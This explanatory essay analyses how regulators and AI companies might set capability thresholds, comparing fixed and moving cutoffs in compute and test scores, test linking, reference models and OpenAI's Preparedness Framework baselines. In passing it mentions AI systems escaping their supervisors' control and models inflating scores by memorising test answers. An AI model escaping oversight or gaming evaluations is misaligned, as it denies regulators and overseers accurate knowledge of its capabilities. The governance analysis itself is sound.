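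The definition of superintelligence affects only the programme's research. The Department of Energy would study whether the systems it tests could become superintelligent, and develop options for preventing or managing this, including nationalisation. The bill gives no reason for using human performance as the reference, but it begins with a warning that AI is approaching "human-level capabilities in virtually all domains" and lists labour markets among the things at risk.

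Changing the compute threshold would be harder under S 2938 than in the EU. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only if a joint resolution approving it became law. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) reported in March that Senator Marsha Blackburn had joined the bill's sponsors. The bill was still in committee, and AI industry opposition seemed likely to be an obstacle.

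### All humans, or human experts?

The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Aguirre heads, sets a higher bar. It describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform "all humans" on essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support.

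If a regulator took this literally, a system wouldn't count as superhuman at a task as long as one person could still beat it. A system could be better than 99% of experts in every field and remain legal. The regulator would have to find the best people in each field, as for Level 5, and also decide how large a margin is significant and how many exceptions "essentially all" allows.

A ban on development also has to work before the banned system exists. Nobody can compare an unfinished model with all humans, so the regulator would have to extrapolate from weaker models or use a proxy such as computation. The statement calls for a policy, so it doesn't need to include a solution to this problem, but legislation would.

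In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes rules that become stricter as a system combines more of three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. He counts a system's intelligence as high if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks. He also wants hard limits on computation. Comparing systems with people suits his concerns, because a system has to be about as capable as the people who do a job before it can replace them, and about as capable as its supervisors before it can escape their control.

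Aguirre's reference group of experts is narrower than "humans" in the US bill and easier to reach than "all humans" in the statement. A regulator could recruit 100 practising lawyers and use their median score, but would first have to decide how much experience makes a lawyer an expert. Aguirre describes generality as wide scope, success at tasks the system wasn't specifically trained for and an ability to learn new ones. A law would have to turn that description into a list of tasks and a numerical cutoff.

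It would also need a test of autonomy, which depends heavily on the software around a model. A company could sell a general, expert-level model that only answers questions, and a customer could add a program that lets it work alone for days. The words "can easily be modified" in the US bill's definition of superintelligence are meant for cases like this, but an enforcer would still have to decide what counts as easy.

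## Which cutoffs stay fixed as models improve?

Suppose the regulator in the running example uses the same 400 questions for three years, and companies keep their older models on sale. In year 1, the models score 60%, 72% and 82%. Year 2 adds three that score 78%, 87% and 91%, and year 3 adds the five that score between 93% and 95%. For simplicity, suppose competence at this one task is enough to restrict a model. The table shows how many models each rule restricts and, in brackets, the highest score among those it leaves unrestricted.

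| Rule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human median: 70% or more | 2 (60%) | 5 (60%) | 10 (60%) |
| Pass mark: 80% or more | 1 (72%) | 3 (78%) | 8 (78%) |
| Within 5 points of the best model | 1 (72%) | 2 (82%) | 6 (87%) |

In year 2, the best-model rule stops counting the 82% model as general. The model's answers haven't changed, but the best score has risen from 82% to 91%, which raises the cutoff from 77% to 86%. In year 3 the cutoff reaches 90%, and the 87% model falls below it too. The other two rules never stop counting a model as general once it has qualified.

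The best-model rule also restricts three times as many models in year 3 as in year 2, even though its cutoff rose. The test has saturated, so the five new models score within 2 points of each other and last year's best is only 4 points behind the leader. Tying the cutoff to the best model's score therefore doesn't guarantee that only a few models will be restricted.

### Softer ways of following the leaders

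A regulator could judge each model only once, on release. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* likewise applies "frontier" to models that were among the top ten by training computation when they came out. In the example, the 82%, 87% and 91% models would stay restricted, but a new model scoring 85% in year 3 would be unrestricted, even though it is stronger than the 82% model from year 1.

Another option is to let models keep frontier status for longer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a model as frontier if it outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a similar definition, covering systems no more than a year behind the best. Under the Forum's definition, the 82% model would still count in year 2, because no year-old model beats it. It would drop out in year 3, when the 87% and 91% models are a year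 old.

Neither version works for a ban. Suppose the regulator bans every model within 5 points of the best, which removes the 82% model in year 1. The best remaining model scores 72%, so the cutoff drops to 67% and that model is banned too. The 60% model is then the best, so it is also banned. The regulator could prevent this by continuing to count banned models in the comparison. But then a company that broke the ban, or operated in a country without one, would raise the cutoff for everyone else.

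Proposals for a ban tend to use fixed numbers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Four of the proposals limit training computation. One would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, another above 10^25, and two, including Aguirre's, above 10^27.

A fixed limit on training computation permits more capable models over time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) points out that better algorithms reduce the computation needed to build a model with dangerous capabilities. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, then after three years a limit of 10^25 FLOP would permit capabilities that had originally required 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

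### How many models would a regulator have to handle?

In 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed different compute thresholds. They projected how much compute developers would use for training each year, then divided it among larger and smaller models based on how developers had divided it in the past.

| Threshold | Forecast |
|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028 |
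| More than 10^26 FLOP | 45 to 148 models by the end of 2028 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far | 14 to 16 models a year, 2025 to 2028 |

The first two rows are 90% confidence intervals. Kumar and Manning expected the number of new models above these fixed thresholds to rise each year. The last row gives their median forecasts for the four years, so it shows how little the expected number changes from year to year, not how uncertain the forecasts are.

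The best later count for the 10^25 threshold is a list by Epoch AI that runs to mid-2025. It contains 33 models estimated to have reached the threshold, and Epoch couldn't rule out another 22. The oldest of the 33 is GPT-4, from March 2023, so they arrived at about 15 a year. Reaching the forecast's low end of 103 models by the end of 2028 would take about 20 a year from mid-2025, a modest acceleration, while reaching its high end of 306 would take nearly 80 a year, about five times the earlier pace. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months, which suggests that the pace was picking up.

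Even the count of 33 is uncertain, because many developers don't say how much computation they used. Epoch labels only nine of its entries high-precision. It estimated some of the others from the models' test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tried it on models whose computation was known. GPT-4's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP exceeds the threshold by only about the same factor.

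Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) made a separate forecast. It estimated the size of the largest future training runs from investment, hardware prices and run length. It then projected how many notable models would come out each year and drew their sizes from the historical distribution. It projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. A smooth curve between those points gives about 120 at the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's range. This is only modest support for their range, since both forecasts extrapolate past trends.

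Epoch was less certain about how many models would be near the largest training run. For 2030, it projected 11 models trained with more than a tenth of the largest run's computation, but 3 in its conservative scenario and 56 in its aggressive one. A threshold tied to the largest run should therefore cover far fewer models than a fixed one, but the number could still vary a lot.

A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run could also change suddenly. Before xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, the largest run on Epoch's list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24. Grok-3 took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Its release would have raised the threshold to 4.6 × 10^25 and ended the restrictions on three competitors' models, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

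All these figures concern computation. Training runs can keep getting larger, but test scores can't go above 100%, so Kumar and Manning's steady count of 14 to 16 models a year doesn't show that a rule based on distance from the best score would be equally steady. In the running example, saturation tripled the number of models such a rule covered in a single year.

### The case for letting a cutoff move

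A fixed cutoff eventually covers ordinary products. The European Commission now uses a threshold of 10^23 FLOP as its main test for general-purpose models. According to Epoch AI, only two models had exceeded that threshold in 2020, but developers released over 40 such models in 2023 alone, and the total had reached at least 324 by May 2025.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that a fixed threshold will eventually cover smaller companies that may not be able to comply. It proposes regulating the companies at the frontier instead of individual models. This would give a regulator fewer entities to oversee, since one company may have dozens of models. But it wouldn't cap capability, because a small company outside the scheme could release a model as capable as the ones inside it.

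The number of models also affects how well the regulator can work. If a full examination takes one person-year, 30 examiners can examine 15 models a year and spend the rest of their time on follow-up. With 80 new models a year, they would have to rush or fall behind, and the most dangerous model might get no more attention than a writing assistant that is three years old.

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest a way to save some of this work. Every model would first take one cheap test, MMLU-Pro, and those that scored below 65% would need no further testing. The rest would take two more cheap tests, and only those that scored at least 40% on one and 45% on the other would go on to the expensive ones. The percentages are illustrative. This saves money on weak models but doesn't help much when hundreds of models are strong enough to pass.

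### The case for holding it still

The obvious problem with a moving cutoff is that it permits more capable models as the frontier advances. In the running example, the strongest unrestricted model scores 72% in year 1, 82% in year 2 and 87% in year 3. The model that scores 82% is restricted in year 1 and becomes unrestricted in year 2 without becoming any safer.

A model can quickly fall below a cutoff set as a fraction of the largest training run's computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the computation used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, the world's largest training run would be less than one-tenth the size of the new largest run after about 20 months.

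A cap is also no less necessary when there are more models. If one model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, a hundred such models from a hundred companies would be harder to control. A regulator who raised the cutoff to shorten the list would drop these models just as they became widely available.

Still, the original cutoff may have been wrong. If hundreds of models have been above it for years and caused little harm, that is some evidence that it was too low. *Frontier AI Regulation* gives two good reasons for changing which models count as frontier: society may have better defences, or people may understand the risks better. A regulator could raise a fixed cutoff for either reason but would have to produce evidence about the risk, whereas a relative cutoff rises automatically whenever someone releases a better model.

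A fixed cutoff also needs lasting political support. If it restricts products that millions of people use every day, legislators may repeal it, which would be worse than raising it too far. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that any threshold written into rules should be able to change over time, because a measure that works now may work less well in a year. This is a good reason to include a procedure for amendments, but not to tie the cutoff to the best current model.

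Moving cutoffs need updating too, unless the law gives a formula for adjusting them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the AI Act has no such formula for its compute threshold, which is still at its original level. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose regular reviews with help from expert groups.

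### Carrying a mark over to new questions

A cutoff based on people's scores or a pass mark stayed fixed in the example because the questions never changed. But questions leak, and sometimes turn out to be faulty, so they need replacing. To keep the required ability the same, the regulator has to link each new version of the test to the old one, usually by keeping some questions in both.

Suppose 320 of the 400 questions leak and the other 80 stay secret. The regulator writes 320 replacements and gives the new version to a fresh group of people:

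| | Original group | New group |
|---|---|---|
| 80 shared questions | 70% | 76% |
| 320 questions that leaked | 70% | not tested |
| 320 replacements | not tested | 74% |

Without the shared questions, the regulator would see that people averaged 70% on the leaked questions and 74% on the replacements. The replacements would look 4 points easier, so the regulator might raise the pass mark from 80% to 84%.

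This would be a mistake, because the new group did 6 points better than the original group on the shared questions. It would probably have averaged about 76% on the leaked questions, but it got 74% on the replacements, which means the replacements are about 2 points harder. The pass mark on them should go down to 78%, which lowers the mark for the whole test from 320 correct answers to 314.

The same calculation preserves a human median. If the median in the original group was 70%, its equivalent on the replacements is about 68%. A regulator who used the new group's results instead would set the cutoff at about 74% and exclude some models that the original group's median would have included.

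This simple method assumes that the difference in difficulty is 2 points for everyone. That is reasonable for scores in the 70s, but not near 100%, where even quite different questions produce similar scores. Item response theory handles this better because it estimates the difficulty of each question. Both methods need shared questions that resemble the rest of the test.

The shared questions also have to stay secret, especially if the regulator uses AI models as the test-takers. Suppose a group of models would get 76% on the shared questions honestly, but scores 82% because it has memorised the answers to 20 of the 80. If it gets 74% on the replacement questions, the replacements look 8 points harder instead of 2, and the regulator cuts the pass mark to 72%. This makes the cap too strict, whereas not linking at all made it too lenient.

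Small errors can add up over many updates. If a regulator replaces questions every six months for ten years and each link between versions has an independent error of 1 point, the combined error after 20 links is about 4.5 points (the square root of 20), which is enough to change the status of models near the cutoff. The regulator can reduce the problem by keeping a reserve of original questions and linking every new version directly to those, instead of only to the previous version.

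### Keeping a reference model running

A named reference model can also link two tests. If the rule defines a competent model as one that does at least as well as GPT-4o, the regulator can give GPT-4o the new questions and use its score as the new cutoff. The two tests don't need to share any questions, because GPT-4o takes both.

A stored copy of a model is in some ways a better test-taker than a person, because it stays the same and can answer thousands of new questions in an afternoon. Lawyers who took a test in 2026 will have forgotten some things and learned others by 2036.

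The rule has to identify that copy exactly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that companies make small changes to their models' weights almost every week, so a product name can refer to many slightly different models. The regulator also must be able to run the copy years later. A company may stop offering a model once it has better ones, and outsiders can't run it if the weights are private. The law could require the company to deposit a copy with the regulator, or it could name a model whose weights are public, such as Llama 3.1 405B.

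The regulator also has to preserve the software around the reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the testing instructions as the tools for AI agents improve. But rerunning GPT-4o with much better tools would raise its score, and with it the cutoff. For a cap, the regulator should keep running the reference model with its original tools and test new models with the best tools available, since those are what people will use.

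A single reference model doesn't link the old and new questions very precisely. If it scores 80% on 400 old questions and 75% on 400 new ones, the standard error of the 5-point difference is about 3 points. The model may also have unusual weaknesses that distort the cutoff. If the new questions required reading clocks and the model was unusually bad at that, the cutoff would be too low. Using several reference models of similar ability would reduce both problems.

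A regulator who wanted a permanent cap could use Hobbhahn and colleagues' arithmetic but would have to drop their six-monthly threshold updates.

### What happens if nobody links the new tasks?

Suppose a regulator restricts models that score at least 80% on a test, then keeps that pass mark but replaces the questions with harder ones. On the simplest item response curve, a model scores 80% if its ability is 1.4 units above the questions' difficulty. If the new questions are one unit harder, the same model scores about 60% and is no longer restricted. A model now needs one more unit of ability to reach the mark.

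A human percentile is less sensitive to this, because harder questions lower people's scores too. But it still depends on what kinds of question are in the test. Model B scored 72% when the typical skilled adult scored 70%. Suppose testers replace 100 of the 400 questions with a new kind that people find easy and AI models find hard. If people get 90% on the new questions and Model B gets 60%, the scores become:

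| | 300 old questions | 100 new questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical skilled adult | 70% | 90% | 75% |
| Model B | 72% | 60% | 69% |

Model B has fallen from above the human median to below it, although neither the model nor the people have changed. It would need to score 80% on the old questions to get back to the median without improving on the new ones.

The proposal by Morris and colleagues relies on finding tasks that people can do and a system can't, so testers have a reason to add questions like these. That makes sense if the aim is to stop companies from claiming too much. Under a cap, however, hard-working testers will keep finding reasons to release existing models.

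The number of tasks can shift in the same way. A system that matches skilled adults on 12 of 20 tasks counts as general if the cutoff is a majority. If testers add ten tasks on which it fails, it succeeds on 12 of 30 and counts as narrow. A rule that required 11 tasks would still cover it, but each new task would give other systems another chance to reach 11, so the rule could cover more systems as the list grew. A regulator who wants to avoid both effects has to keep a fixed list for the cutoff and report results on new tasks separately.

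### OpenAI's 2021 baseline

AI companies face a similar problem when they assess whether a model makes it easier to cause harm, because they must choose what to compare it with. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches the "High" threshold, and during development for one that reaches "Critical".

OpenAI's biological and chemical threshold has a fixed baseline. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, quotes the definition. A model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". That baseline predates chatbots such as ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022.

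The date matters because help can increase in small steps. Suppose 5% of novices could complete some dangerous procedure with the tools of 2021, and that three successive models raise this to 10%, 16% and 23%. If "meaningful" help means a gain of at least 10 percentage points:

| Model | Success rate | Gain over 2021 tools | Gain over previous best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 5 points | 5 points |
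| Second | 16% | 11 points | 6 points |
| Third | 23% | 18 points | 7 points |

The second and third models reach the threshold when compared with the 2021 baseline. If each model were instead compared with the best tool already available, none would reach it, even though the success rate had more than quadrupled.

Comparing a model with current tools is useful because a company's safeguards may not prevent much harm if a novice can already get the same help from a rival's model. But if every company reasons this way, they can all keep releasing slightly better models, and none will ever be responsible for a meaningful increase in the help available.

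The 2021 baseline will get harder to test. A company that runs an experiment in 2026 has to find novices for the comparison group and keep them away from chatbots and AI-written search results. Some will already have learned relevant things from AI. Keeping good records from an early comparison group would be easier, but those records only cover the tasks that group attempted.

Choosing a date doesn't determine how much help is too much, either. One criticism in the commentary is that the threshold could refer to enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. In the example, two models meet a cutoff of a 10-point gain, but none meet one of 20 points.

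The High threshold for AI self-improvement is defined by comparing a model's help with OpenAI researchers' "2024 baseline", but the cybersecurity threshold has no date. A model reaches it by removing "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". If defenders use AI to fix their software, a reasonably hardened target in 2028 will be harder to break into than one in 2025. A model will then need more skill to reach the threshold, and an unchanged model could drop below it. That may be appropriate for cyberattacks, because better defences reduce the danger, but it means this threshold isn't fixed in the way the biological one is.

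OpenAI was still using the framework to assess new models in August 2026, when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. But a company can change a baseline in its own policy whenever it likes, whereas a date in a statute would stay until legislators changed it. OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023, and in the April 2025 revision it moved persuasion out of the framework, to be handled under other policies.
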